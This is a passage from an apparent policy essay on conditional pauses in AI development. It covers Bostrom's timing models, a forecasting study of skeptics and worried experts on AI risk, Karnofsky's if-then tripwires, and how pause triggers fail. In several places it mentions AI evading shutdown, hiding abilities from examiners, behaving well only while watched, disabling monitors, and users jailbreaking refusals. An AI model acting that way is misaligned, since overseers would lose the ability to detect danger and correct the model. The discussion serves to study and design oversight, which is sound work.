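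If AGI is already available and the slower of those middle rates applies, the best wait is 3.6 months for an initial risk of 5%, 1.3 years for 20%, and 6.3 years for 80%. Each wait ends exactly when the assumed rate of progress drops, so the precise lengths reflect the assumptions rather than facts about AI. The general pattern is more credible. A wait of 1.3 years would cut a 20% risk to about 10.5%, while about 1% of the people now alive would die during it. Another year would cut the risk by only half a percentage point more, which is less than the person-affecting view requires to justify waiting.

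Bostrom then also lets the decision-maker speed up the years before AGI, and sums up the resulting strategy as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". With five years to go, slow safety progress and an initial risk of 20%, the best choice is to skip all five years, if that were possible, and then wait 1.3 years.

Both moral views support the late pause, because it reduces the risk by far more than either requires. They disagree about the rush, which skipped five years that would have cut the risk at launch from about 10.5% to 8.1% with the same final pause. On the person-affecting view, that reduction of 2.4 percentage points does not justify five more years of deaths, which are equivalent to about 3.75 points of risk. On the impersonal view, it would justify a delay of about 24 million years. So people who hold these views could agree to stop just before general release and still disagree about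 everything that comes earlier.

Bostrom's last model adds safety tests. When AGI first exists, nobody knows how risky it is, and seven levels of risk from 1% to 99% are equally likely. Researchers run a new test each time their work has cut the risk by another fifth, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. Researchers can use these tests to tell a very risky system from a fairly safe one, but not a 20% risk from a 10% one. The best plan is now to launch soon if the system passes and keep working if it fails, rather than to launch on a fixed date.

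The tests can lead to either more or less caution. In one scenario they lengthen the average wait from 3.9 to about 5 years and reduce the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another they shorten the wait from 6.3 to 4.2 years and raise the risk from 15.4% to 16.9%. Both changes are improvements by the model's measure, but the largest gain in any scenario is under 4%. Bostrom attributes the small gains partly to his assumption that the tests are infrequent and insensitive. He also stresses that tests are useful only if the people in charge are willing to act on them.

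Under a conditional pause, developers continue until a danger sign appears, whereas under Bostrom's rule they stop once they have AGI, and tests help to decide when they may release it. His rule stops only the release, so anyone who fears that an AGI could escape or deceive its examiners while researchers study it will want the stop to come earlier.

Bostrom thinks that regulation allowing AGI only once it meets safety standards might be better in theory than a ban, but that sufficiently precise criteria would be hard to write. He also worries that a short pause could become permanent. If the people who control the launch are always healthy enough to prefer waiting, each new group may find its own reasons to delay.

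### Objections to counting only existing people

Bostrom's paper drew a long discussion on LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers write. Oliver Habryka, who helps run the forum, objected that the paper's choice of ethics determined its conclusion. He argued that if humanity should gamble almost anything on the immortality of people now alive, and only AI can provide it, then humanity should obviously gamble on AI. He added that, by the same reasoning, every earlier generation should have risked the species for a slim chance of living forever.

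In his replies under *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom concedes part of this. He says the person-affecting view may be one component of a more plausible view and is worth studying separately, but he does not claim it is correct. He also argues that governments behave more as if they want to benefit current citizens than as if they were neutral between them and all possible future people. Habryka answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction, and that states plan for nuclear waste and climate change decades ahead or longer. Both points are right. Government behaviour is good evidence against the pure impersonal view, but it is poor evidence for a view on which it doesn't matter whether there are any future generations.

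Jan Kulveit, an AI alignment researcher, objected that even if only existing people matter, they want things that a count of healthy years leaves out, such as happy lives for their children, a world that does not end and a world they can understand. Bostrom replied that concern for others can favor either a slower or a faster launch, because grandparents who want a slower one for their grandchildren's sake have grandchildren who want a faster one for their grandparents' sake. Häggström notes that this covers only people already alive, so the calculation leaves out his own concern for future generations. That seems a real gap, because people not yet born cannot want a faster launch for their grandparents' sake, so concern for them does not cancel out.

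Another commenter used Bostrom's timing model to calculate how much a little concern for the future would matter. After reproducing his table of waiting times, the commenter worked out how long people would wait if they gave up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. With a 20% initial risk that falls by a tenth each year, the best wait rose from 8 months to 11 years. Life expectancy would fall from about 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch would fall from about 19% to 6%. The same sacrifice added at least four years to every wait in the table.

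People can also disagree about the value of a very long life. One participant observed that few people give radical life extension any priority, and that many dislike the idea. In the simple model, someone who wants only an ordinary lifespan would accept no risk unless AI also made life better. If it made life twice as good, they would accept a risk of up to 50%. This is a disagreement in attitude, but it doesn't concern future generations, so two people who both hold the person-affecting view could still accept very different levels of risk.

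Someone else proposed a variation on the 97% figure. Bostrom remarks in a footnote that his probability of doom could also stand for the share of humanity that dies, so the simple model treats a 97% chance of killing everyone as equal to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest can live for 1,400 years. Nearly everyone would find the second option monstrous, yet anyone who cares at all about the future should prefer it, since some people survive. Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that killing people selected at random may be morally different from allowing technology to advance. His reply implies that a rise in average life expectancy is not enough to justify a policy.

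The best wait under the model gets shorter each year because the risk falls during the wait. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is 9.4 years today and 8.4 years next year, when the risk is 45%. A commenter was therefore mistaken to suggest that if the best wait is three years now, it will still be three years next year and every year after that. The danger of endless delay comes from changes in who decides, as Bostrom describes, not from the formula.

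Häggström also asks who may take the gamble, which neither moral view answers. He thinks that requiring every person's consent would amount to a ban, but that builders of superintelligence should at least have the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Bostrom says in the forum discussion that one can work out how a choice would affect people's interests without settling who should make it. It is fair to separate the two questions, but someone who demands consent will object to going ahead at any level of risk until people have been asked, and a trigger negotiated by companies or a few governments would not meet that demand.

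Häggström and Kulveit accuse Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey, in which someone promotes a bold claim and retreats to a modest one when challenged. They expect readers to conclude that speed is good, while Bostrom can defend the paper as exploring only one moral view. Bostrom thought it plausible that people would quote him that way. He writes that the analysis does not on its own support any policy, but he also compares superintelligence to surgery for a fatal condition without adding that a patient risks only his own life.

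### Giving weight to both views

Few people hold either view in its pure form. In 2003 Bostrom thought that some mixed views would reach a conclusion similar to the utilitarian one, which puts safety ahead of speed. Whether a mixed view does so depends on how it combines the two.

One way to combine the moral views is to add up everything that each one values. A participant in the forum discussion put the number of potential future people at more than 10²³ and complained that such numbers reduce everyone now alive to a rounding error. The arithmetic supports the complaint. Even for a person who gives future lives only a hundredth of the weight of present ones, a one-year pause is worthwhile if it cuts risk by about one in a billion, which is about the same threshold as on the pure impersonal view.

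The other way is to give each view a share of the decision, regardless of how large its numbers are. Bostrom calls this a "moral parliament", in which each ethical view has its own caucus. A simple version treats losing everything as equally bad on both views, then averages the two. The next table shows the result for the three-year pause with a one-in-eleven chance of success.

| Weight on the impersonal view | Action threshold |
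|---|---|
| None | 20% |
| 10% | 18.5% |
| 50% | 11% |
| 90% | 2.4% |
| All | 3 in 100 million |

Under this method the moral gap is much smaller, and ordinary tests can close most of it. In the running example, the caution-favouring side puts a 14% probability on danger when the trigger does not go off, so it accepts the trigger on its merits as long as it gives the impersonal view no more than about 37% of the weight. At equal weights it would reject this trigger but accept a somewhat better one, with a hit rate above about 92% and the same false-alarm rate. The acceleration-favouring side would accept all these triggers, because giving more weight to the future only makes it more willing to stop after an alarm.

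A negotiator could therefore learn more by asking how someone combines the two views than which one she holds. Someone who adds up lives can accept a conditional pause only as second best, however accurate its trigger becomes. Someone who divides the decision between the two views will respond to better evidence about the trigger, and most of her remaining disagreement is about how likely the danger is and what a pause could achieve.

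## What skeptics and worried forecasters say would change their minds

The second premise of the compromise argument is that some observable sign tracks the danger. The running example assumes such a sign, with a 90% hit rate and a 5% false-alarm rate that both sides accept. In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how people predict events, tried to find out which signs people who disagree about AI would accept.

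### Eight weeks of argument

The institute recruited 22 people for an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents must state each other's views fairly and look for evidence that would change their minds. Eleven were skeptics who had put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 below 1%. Nine of these were "superforecasters", generalists with strong forecasting records, and two were subject experts. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalist researchers whom the organisers expected to put the chance of catastrophe above 10%. Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, recommended some of them.

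*Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-week project in which skeptics and worried forecasters debated mainly whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years. They argued on a forum and met in pairs for about 35 moderated calls. The typical skeptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31.

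The worried group's median forecast fell from 25% to 20%, and the skeptics' median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The debate contributed little to this small convergence. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, and three of them attributed this to the increased political and public response to AI since the release of GPT-4.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each side could list most of the other's best arguments in a survey afterwards. A reader commenting on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out one notable omission. The worried group's list of its own arguments began with the claim that human survival requires many things to go right. The skeptics left this claim out when they listed the worried group's arguments, although it mirrors their own argument that extinction requires many things to go wrong.

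### Two measures of a telling sign

Participants and moderators proposed about 250 possible cruxes, and Rosenberg and colleagues turned the most promising into forecasting questions, nearly all about events before 2030. Participants estimated how likely each event was and how likely a catastrophe would be if it happened. The team then scored the questions in two ways.

They call the first score "value of information", but it differs from the value of information in a decision, which is how much better a person expects to do by waiting for evidence. Theirs measures how far she expects her belief to move, in either direction. If *p* is her credence in catastrophe now, *s* the chance of the sign, and *q*₁ and *q*₀ her credences with and without it, the score is

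*s* × D(*q*₁, *p*) + (1 − *s*) × D(*q*₀, *p*),

where D(*q*, *p*) = *q* log(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *q*) log((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)), with logarithms to base 10.

In one of the study's examples, Alice puts the chance of catastrophe at 20% and the chance that AI will copy itself and avoid shutdown by 2030 at 35%. If AI does this, her estimate of the chance of catastrophe will rise to 28%, and if it doesn't, her estimate will fall to 15.7%. The question scores 0.0045, which is about 2% of the score for perfect foresight (0.217), meaning learning for certain whether the catastrophe will happen. That was a good result by the study's standards. The trigger in the running example would score about 46% of perfect foresight for the acceleration-favouring side and 61% for the caution-favouring side.

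The other score, the value of discrimination, measures how much a question would shrink the disagreement between two people. If their credences are *a* and *b*, their disagreement is

(*a* − *b*) × log(odds of *a* / odds of *b*).

The disagreement between two people is measured by adding together how much forecasting accuracy each would gain by adopting the other's view if the other were right. The value of discrimination is how much this number is expected to fall once they learn whether the sign has appeared. Because the two usually disagree about how likely the sign is, the calculation uses the geometric mean of their odds. A positive score means they should end up closer together, and a negative score means further apart.

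In the running example, the ratio between the two sides' odds stays the same, so the disagreement is proportional to the gap in percentage points. That gap is 58 points now, and would be about 70 after an alarm and 13 if there is no alarm. Using a 23% chance of an alarm, which lies between the two sides' estimates, the expected gap is about 26 points. The trigger would therefore be expected to close about 54% of the disagreement, compared with about 5% for the best question in the study that would resolve by 2030.

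### The replication question

That question was whether METR, or a similar project, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models could plan their own replication, acquire resources and evade shutdown "in the wild". It closely resembles the trigger that the anonymous 2023 essay proposed for a conditional pause. For 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one skeptic and one worried participant, either the short or the long version of this question would have been the best at narrowing their disagreement. The next best question was best for only seven pairs.

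Whether evaluators would find these abilities mattered to both groups, for different reasons. Skeptics gave little weight to theoretical arguments, but a real demonstration would impress them. The median skeptic put the chance of catastrophe at 1% if the evaluators found these abilities, up from 0.1%. Worried participants mostly thought the finding unlikely by 2030, but they took the possibility seriously enough that years without it would mildly reassure them.

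The pair at the middle of the ranking are called Blake and Yael in the study. Blake, a skeptic, put the chance of catastrophe at 0.2% and the chance of the finding at 15%. Yael put them at 22.9% and 31.5%. If the evaluators found the abilities, Blake's estimate of catastrophe would rise only to 0.22% and Yael's to 30.5%, so the gap would widen from about 23 points to 30. If they did not, the gap would narrow to about 19. On average, it would shrink by about one point.

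Their forecasts imply a hit rate and a false-alarm rate, which can be compared with the running example. Here a hit means the sign appears by 2030 and a catastrophe follows by 2100.

| | Running example | Yael | Blake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of the sign if the catastrophe will happen | 90% | 42% | 16.5% |
| Chance of the sign if it won't | 5% | 28% | 15% |
| The sign multiplies the odds of catastrophe by | 18 | 1.5 | 1.1 |

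Neither of them thinks the sign is strong evidence, and they disagree about what it shows. Yael would need to see seven or eight independent signs of this strength to get as much evidence as one alarm provides in the running example. Real signs would probably not be independent, since if AI can evade shutdown, it is also more likely to do other alarming things. The study didn't include questions about how participants would react to several signs together.

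The pair's forecasts also weaken the idea that each side expects to be proved right. The median worried participant gave the replication finding only a 25% chance by 2030, so even the worried group mostly expected no alarm. The skeptics gave it 1%, and this gap produces the pattern that Kartik, Lee and Suen predicted. By the study's measure, the worried group expects the skeptics to learn about 120 times as much from the answer as the skeptics expect to.

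These figures are not a good guide to a pause trigger's hit rate. The study's question was about 2100, and a test in the 2020s can't reveal much about a system built in the 2080s. A pause trigger only has to show whether the next step is dangerous, which is easier.

The study also asked whether a catastrophe would happen, but a decision to pause depends on whether going ahead would cause one. Suppose someone thinks continuing after an alarm would carry a 60% risk, but expects the alarm to lead to a pause that prevents two-thirds of those catastrophes. Her forecast after the alarm would be 20%, which might be lower than before, even though the alarm had made her more afraid of going ahead. Several worried participants reasoned this way. Some said finding these abilities would reduce their concern because it would show that the evaluations worked or prompt governments to act. Others would be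 more worried because it would mean powerful AI was arriving sooner, and some thought the two effects would cancel out.

Participants may also have pictured different events when they read the same question. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that a worried person might imagine an AI resisting a powerful government, while a skeptic imagines a case that only technically meets the criteria. A skeptic called James objected that a model might have the three abilities only barely, and that having them in a test is not the same as using them to harm people. Skeptics and worried people might agree much more about a specific incident than about a question written years earlier.

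The question also requires evaluators to find all three abilities, so an AI agent that broke out of a test environment and into another company's computers would not by itself settle it. A looser question in the same study asked whether a developer would try to disable or destroy a system that cost at least $10 million because the system had sought power, and autonomous hacking would count as seeking power. The worried group gave this a 30% chance and the skeptics 5%, but if it happened, the median skeptic's risk estimate would rise only to 0.2%.

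### Signs that move only one side

The answers to most of the other questions would move one group's forecasts much more than the other's. The table gives each group's median forecast of catastrophe by 2100, both if the event happens by 2030 and if it doesn't. Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person.

| Event by 2030 | Worried group: if it happens / if not | Skeptics: if it happens / if not |
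|---|---|---|
| Evaluators find the replication abilities | 25% / 23% | 1.0% / 0.10% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 17% / 23% | 1.3% / 0.10% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 6% / 32% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| Experts accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 2% / 24% | 0.10% / 0.10% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk from AI at 5% or more | 28% / 17% | 1.0% / 0.02% |
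| The US government requires tests before deployment | 21% / 21% | 0.10% / 0.10% |

The most informative question for each group was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The skeptics would follow superforecasters and the worried group would follow alignment researchers, presumably because they expected those people to have seen good evidence. The median skeptic would not change their view at all if alignment researchers changed theirs. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the question about alignment researchers would widen the disagreement by about 10%, more than any other, because the researchers would probably not become less worried, which would make the worried group more worried. A trigger that relies on a panel of experts could have the same problem if only one side trusts the panel.

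The worried group's other leading questions were mostly about alignment and the abilities of misaligned AI, although it also gave weight to war between major powers. The skeptics cared more about whether anyone could build technology capable of killing everyone, and whether AI would seek power in practice. Average US economic growth of 4% a year up to 2030 would not have changed either group's median forecast, although people often discuss an early economic boom as a sign of transformative AI.

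Participants disagreed about what faster economic growth would mean. Ten thought that a year before 2070 in which the world economy grew by more than 15% would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw such growth as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as evidence that dangerous AI was close. The second premise fails for a sign like this, since the same event would alarm some people and reassure others.

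The two disasters in the table would make skeptics 13 times as worried as before, but they are not a better trigger for a pause. The first would have to kill at least 10,000 people or cause $1 billion of damage, and the second at least 100,000 people or $10 billion, within three years. Skeptics gave this only a 0.25% chance, and a rule that waits for 100,000 deaths would come too late to prevent them. The worried group's median forecast after such disasters was also unstable, at 37% when participants spent ten minutes on the question and 17% when they spent an hour. Individual answers ranged from 6% to 90%.

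### Better questions from interviews

The participants may have failed to think of the best questions. McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) interviewed 21 experts on AI and existential risk and three superforecasters for a separate project, *Conditional Trees*, about events that would change their estimates of the risk. They turned the responses into 75 questions, and eight superforecasters then estimated how the answer to each would affect their forecast that AI would cause extinction by 2100.

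The researchers compared some of these questions with popular questions about AI on two forecasting websites. Among questions that would resolve by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative. Among questions that would resolve between 2050 and 2070, they were eleven times as informative, but there were so few forecasters that this difference could easily be due to chance.

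Despite their ninefold advantage, the questions from the interviews were still worth only a small fraction of perfect foresight. The best question from the websites, about success in aligning superintelligent AI, was worth 0.28% of perfect foresight. The best from the interviews, whether AI would cause large-scale deaths by 2050 and meet an ineffectual response, was worth 6.3%. The next best, at 3.6%, was whether AI systems would take away people's power by 2030, for instance by freezing the assets of at least 1% of a country's population for over a year.

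Serious harms would again influence skeptical superforecasters the most. McCaslin and colleagues found weak evidence that the experts, who were mostly worried about AI, gave more weight to advanced capabilities and to whether anyone had aligned AI successfully. Their study can't separate the effects of expertise from those of worry, because all the experts in the comparison were highly concerned and all the superforecasters were relatively skeptical.

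This is awkward for a conditional pause, because the evidence skeptics find most convincing tends to arrive late. But the best question combines deaths with a failure to respond, which suggests that the superforecasters would be much less worried by a disaster that people dealt with well. A conditional pause is a commitment to respond, so it might prevent the event that would worry them most.

### Timing and worldview

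The two groups disagreed less when they looked further ahead and considered more kinds of harm. Rosenberg and colleagues asked how likely AI was to cause several severe outcomes, including extinction, the loss of half the human population, and widespread misery, defined as a median rating of life below 4 out of 10.

| When a severe outcome first occurs | Worried group | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
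| 2100–2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200–3023 | 1% | 20% |
| Not in the next thousand years | 60% | 70% |

The worried group gave such an outcome about a 40% chance within a thousand years, and the skeptics about 30%. Both groups thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant mental work by 2100, with a median probability of 88% in the worried group and 90% among the skeptics. But the worried group's median date for AI displacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the skeptics' was 2450, and three of the eleven skeptics answered "never".

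These figures support the view that the disagreement is largely about timing. A skeptic who expects the danger in the 25th century gives up little by accepting a rule that she doesn't expect to trigger a pause until then. But she would also learn very little if the rule hadn't triggered a pause by 2030, because she never expected it to. The best evidence for her would be an early sign of rapid progress. One of the study's better questions was whether the computing power needed to match the best AI systems in some field would fall a hundredfold within a month. Nearly everyone thought that would be bad news.

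Ordinary milestones seem less likely to change skeptics' minds, even when they arrive early. In the institute's 2022 forecasting tournament, superforecasters expected AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035, and experts said 2030. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached gold-medal scores in July 2025. But in the 2023 study, the median skeptic's estimate of the risk of catastrophe was the same whether or not AI learns to write 10,000 lines of code without errors by 2030.

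The two groups' similar estimates of severe harm over a thousand years also partly refer to different harms. Most of the skeptics' 7.6% estimate for the period before 2100 came from scenarios in which AI makes life miserable without killing most people. The largest, at 4%, was people deliberately using AI to do great harm, such as creating a surveillance state. A test for autonomous replication would not detect that, so the two groups could both estimate a high risk of severe harm and still need different triggers for a pause.

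Rosenberg and colleagues also found a difference in worldview that goes beyond AI. Skeptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly and that complicated predictions usually fail. Worried participants started from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and were more willing to trust theoretical arguments with several steps.

Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary disputed this interpretation. One pointed out that it only counts as a worldview if worried people reason this way about other subjects too. Another suggested that anyone who predicts a break with history has to rely on theory, because the historical record favours the other side. A third replied that this does not make such arguments reliable, and that their failure to persuade people with excellent forecasting records was strong evidence against them. That failure deserves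 some weight, but the records come mostly from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years, and nobody has shown that anyone can forecast technology decades ahead.

The difference in worldview may help a conditional pause, because a trigger provides roughly what skeptics who distrust theory but accept demonstrations are asking for. The worried group is harder to satisfy. Its argument never depended on a demonstration, so the absence of one does little to weaken it. The group's median estimate of the probability of catastrophe would fall only from 25% to about 23% if evaluators had not found the replication abilities by 2030.

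The skeptics' estimates were also low because they expected people to react well. They put the chance that people would develop powerful AI but not deploy it widely by 2100 at about 20%, compared with 4% for the worried group, and cited cost and coordinated decisions among the possible reasons. James thought that finding the replication abilities would lead people to strengthen safeguards. Someone who thinks the risk is low partly because humanity will respond to warnings has a reason to support a rule that makes that response more likely. If she opposes such rules because the risk is low, she weakens one of the reasons for her low estimate.

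The study asked skeptics about probabilities, not policy, so they did not necessarily favour acceleration. One said, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk", and another thought a 1% and a 25% chance of losing most of humanity called for the same response. A sign could raise a skeptic's estimate a lot, but whether she then supported a pause would still depend on her values. If the replication finding raised the estimate of someone with these views to 1%, she might well support a pause. She would not if she used the 20% action threshold from the running example. Nor would she if she held the person-affecting view and a pause did as much harm as the earlier calculation assumed, because supporting even a three-year pause that was certain to work would require an estimate of 2.25%.

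### Predicting one's own change of mind

All these results depend on people knowing how they would react to events that have not happened, and the study contains some evidence that they don't. Worried participants mostly said that new AI policies would have little effect on their forecasts, yet in those same eight weeks several lowered their forecasts substantially because of growing attention from governments and the public, including one who went from 60% to 30%.

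Someone negotiating a trigger should therefore treat a statement such as "I would support a pause if evaluators found this" as a rough guide. People may react more strongly to a real event than they predicted, as these participants did, or they may find reasons to dismiss it. Most of the questions will resolve in 2030, and McCaslin and colleagues propose checking then whether forecasters have changed their minds as they said they would.

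## Choosing the danger signs and the standard of proof

People are bad at predicting how they will react to an alarm, which is a reason to agree on the response before one comes. The two sides must write down which sign counts, how strong the evidence must be and what developers must then do. *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Karnofsky, 2024) works through one such rule in detail. Karnofsky wrote it for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace after helping METR develop responsible scaling policies.

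### A worked if-then commitment

The threat in Karnofsky's example is that an AI model could replace an expert adviser on chemical or biological weapons. Few people know how to make such weapons, and very few of those want to. A model that had the same knowledge and could diagnose problems from a photograph of a half-finished project would give any determined user such an adviser.

Karnofsky calls the capability that triggers the rule a tripwire. In this example, it is the ability to give a malicious beginner a substantial chance of producing and releasing a catastrophic weapon. He imagines somebody with a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, but no relevant expertise. He suggests reading "substantial" as, for instance, more than 10%.

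Nobody can run the ideal experiment, in which some beginners get the model, others get only search engines and textbooks, and everyone tries to build the weapon. Researchers could substitute a harmless germ with similar laboratory problems, but that would still be slow and expensive. They could also have a human expert play the part of the AI over a messaging service, see where advice helps most, and turn the transcripts into automatic tests. The cheapest option is to ask the model questions about chemistry and biology.

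These inexpensive tests are useful because they are easier than the real task. A model that fails them is probably far from the tripwire, but one that passes may still be a poor adviser. If these tests alone triggered a pause, they would rarely miss a model that had reached the tripwire, but they would raise many false alarms.

The rule also specifies safeguards. Companies train models to refuse dangerous requests, but users can get round the refusals with certain patterns of dialogue, called jailbreaks, and anyone who obtains a model's weights can undo the training. A developer may therefore offer a model with the tripwire capability only in ways that reliably stop a determined user from getting the dangerous advice. The developer must also store the weights so securely that terrorists would be very unlikely to obtain them. A "red team" tests the first safeguard by attacking the system,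 and certifies it only if the attack fails.

A developer that can't meet these requirements may not deploy or even store the model. In practice, it would have to stop developing stronger models once the tests suggested that the tripwire was near.

An if-then commitment is milder than a conditional pause, because an alarm stops development only if the safeguards are not ready. The side that favours acceleration can therefore sign it more easily. In the running example, that side accepts a trigger with a 90% hit rate only if the false-alarm rate is below about 7.3%. If there is an even chance that adequate safeguards will be ready when the alarm comes, a false alarm does half as much harm on average. The side's action threshold then falls from 20% to about 11%, and it would tolerate a false-alarm rate of almost 15%. This assumes that the safeguards work. A cautious signatory who doubts that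 will count some of the cases where work continues as missed dangers.

### What deserves a tripwire

Few capabilities justify so much machinery. Karnofsky's *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI* (2024) gives five criteria for choosing them:

1. There is a plausible way for the capability to harm society.
2. The safeguards may be hard to put in place. If they are easy, developers can adopt them at once and need no tripwire.
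3. Without safeguards, the damage could be very high. Karnofsky looked for a nontrivial chance of losses above $100 billion, or a substantial chance of losses above $10 billion.
4. The description is precise enough to guide the design of a test.
5. The capability might emerge relatively soon.

He proposes six candidate tripwires. Two concern chemical and biological weapons, one about AI helping beginners and one about AI helping state programmes. Two concern cyberattacks, and the last two are much cheaper mass persuasion and the automation of AI research. He admits that the case for very high damage is weaker for cyberattacks than for some of the others, and that when he wrote, nobody had published an in-depth analysis of the threats behind these tripwires.

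The fourth criterion addresses a weakness in the companies' early policies, which used vague phrases such as "meaningfully improved assistance". Karnofsky wants each tripwire to come with a "limit eval", the hardest relevant test that anyone could run within a year or so. For cyberattacks, experts like those in a middling state programme would use the model to attack consenting organisations, and examiners would see whether they could match the historical achievements of the best programmes. A model that did well might still be harmless in the real world, but no practical test could show this. Karnofsky thinks developers should then assume a strong possibility that it has the capability and act accordingly, which shifts the burden of proof to those who deny the danger.

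### How different triggers fail

A measured capability is only one possible sign of danger. Each kind of sign can miss danger, raise false alarms and be manipulated in its own ways.

| Trigger | How it misses danger | How it raises false alarms | How someone can game it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured capability | Examiners fail to draw out an ability, or the model hides it | The model has memorised similar tasks, or outside defences would prevent the harm | The developer tests half-heartedly |
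| Observed misbehaviour | The model behaves well while people are watching | A harmless error looks like defiance | The developer monitors less, or the model disables the monitor |
| Real incidents | The first serious incident is the catastrophe | Human error caused the incident | The company keeps it quiet |
| Expert risk estimates | Experts have little data and overlook unfamiliar dangers | Experts have little data and overrate familiar fears | The company picks optimistic assumptions |
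| Training compute (the amount of calculation used in training) | Better methods produce a stronger model from the same compute | A large model may be harmless | The developer improves the model in ways the count leaves out |

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks, defines a "Critical" level of cybersecurity capability. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches this level if it can find unknown flaws in secure systems by itself, or if it can plan and carry out sophisticated attacks on well-protected targets with little or no human guidance. This is much more specific than "sufficiently dangerous capabilities", but examiners must still decide which targets are well protected and how much guidance counts as little.

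OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed using a more general measure, perplexity, in November 2026. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and a lower value means better predictions. Pachocki wants developers to agree not to cross limits based on perplexity and other measurements until people can monitor AI better. But according to Mint's *What is perplexity metric*, he concedes that laboratories use different data, so their values are hard to compare. He also concedes that teaching a model to reason step by step makes it far more capable without lowering its perplexity.

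That second flaw would have caused serious misses. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI's graph shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from later stages of training and from reasoning. A perplexity limit set just beyond GPT-4's level might never have been triggered in that time.

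Perplexity still has an advantage over compute, because it reflects improvements in efficiency. Compute is easy to count in advance, but it is a very indirect sign of danger. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends it only as a filter for choosing which models to examine. The European Union's AI Act uses it this way. A general-purpose model whose training took more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing systemic risk, so its provider must test it and report serious incidents, but need not stop work. An American executive order required companies to notify the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, until President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

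Koessler and her colleagues consider risk the ideal measure, because people care about a capability only for the harm it might cause. Other industries limit risk directly. American aviation rules, for example, allow failures that would prevent safe flight and landing no more than once in a billion flight-hours. AI companies had no comparable limits when the paper appeared, and there is little data for estimating the risks. They therefore recommend that companies choose an acceptable level of risk, work out which capabilities would exceed it, and rely mainly on tests for those capabilities.

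A limit on estimated risk also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates. One remedy is to divide a disaster into stages and have different assessors estimate the chance of completing each. For a biological attack, the stages might be having the idea, getting the materials, growing the agent, preparing it and releasing it. Suppose a model raises an attacker's chance of completing each of the five stages from 50% to 60%. No assessor would see a dramatic change, but the chance of completing all five would rise from about 3% to 8%. An assessor who wanted to reassure the public would find it harder to skew the overall estimate without seeing the whole calculation.

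Designers can combine signs with different weaknesses, but the rule for combining them matters. Suppose two independent triggers each have the running example's 90% hit rate and 5% false-alarm rate. If either can start a pause, false alarms almost double, and the acceleration-favouring side refuses to sign. If both must fire, they miss 19% of dangers, and the caution-favouring side refuses. It is better to let either start a pause but raise the cut-off for each. On the bell-curve test described earlier, two triggers with false-alarm rates of 2.5% each would together catch 97% of dangers at a combined false-alarm rate of about 5%, which both sides would accept. The gain depends on independence, however, and a model that deceived its examiners would probably deceive its monitors as well.

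### Why the standard of proof is a moral choice

When the designers choose a cut-off, they are also choosing which mistake they would rather make. The philosopher Richard Rudner made the general point in *The Scientist Qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments* (1953). Evidence never establishes a hypothesis completely, so a scientist who accepts one has to judge that the evidence is strong enough. How strong it should be depends on how bad a mistake would be. People should demand much better evidence that a drug contains no lethal dose of a poison than that a batch of belt buckles has no defects. Philosophers call this the argument from inductive risk.

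Richard Jeffrey replied in 1956 that scientists need not accept or reject hypotheses. They can report how probable a hypothesis is and leave the decision to the people who must act. A vaccine might be safe enough for animals but not for children, so no single standard of acceptance could suit both uses. Rudner had anticipated this reply, arguing that a scientist who reports a probability has already accepted that the probability has that value.

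Jeffrey's division of labour is attractive for a conditional pause, but it needs a change. In the running example, the same alarm leaves one side 27% sure of danger and the other 96% sure, so examiners can't report a single probability that both will accept. They can report how many times more often the result occurs with dangerous models than with harmless ones, which is 18 in the example, and each side can apply that factor to its own starting credence. The negotiators would decide in advance how strong the evidence must be, and the examiners would report how strong it is.

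Heather Douglas showed in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000) why this separation is never complete. In studies of whether dioxins cause cancer in laboratory animals, pathologists who looked at the same slides of rat liver disagreed about which showed tumours. A scientist who counts borderline cases as tumours will overstate the danger more often, while one who does not will understate it more often. AI examiners face similar choices. As Karnofsky notes, a model that seems to lack an ability may show it with different prompts, additional training or better tools, and a model that seems to have one may only have memorised similar tasks. Examiners must decide how long to keep trying and which successes to discount, and these choices change the error rates before anyone applies the agreed cut-off.

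### Three wordings and whom they favour

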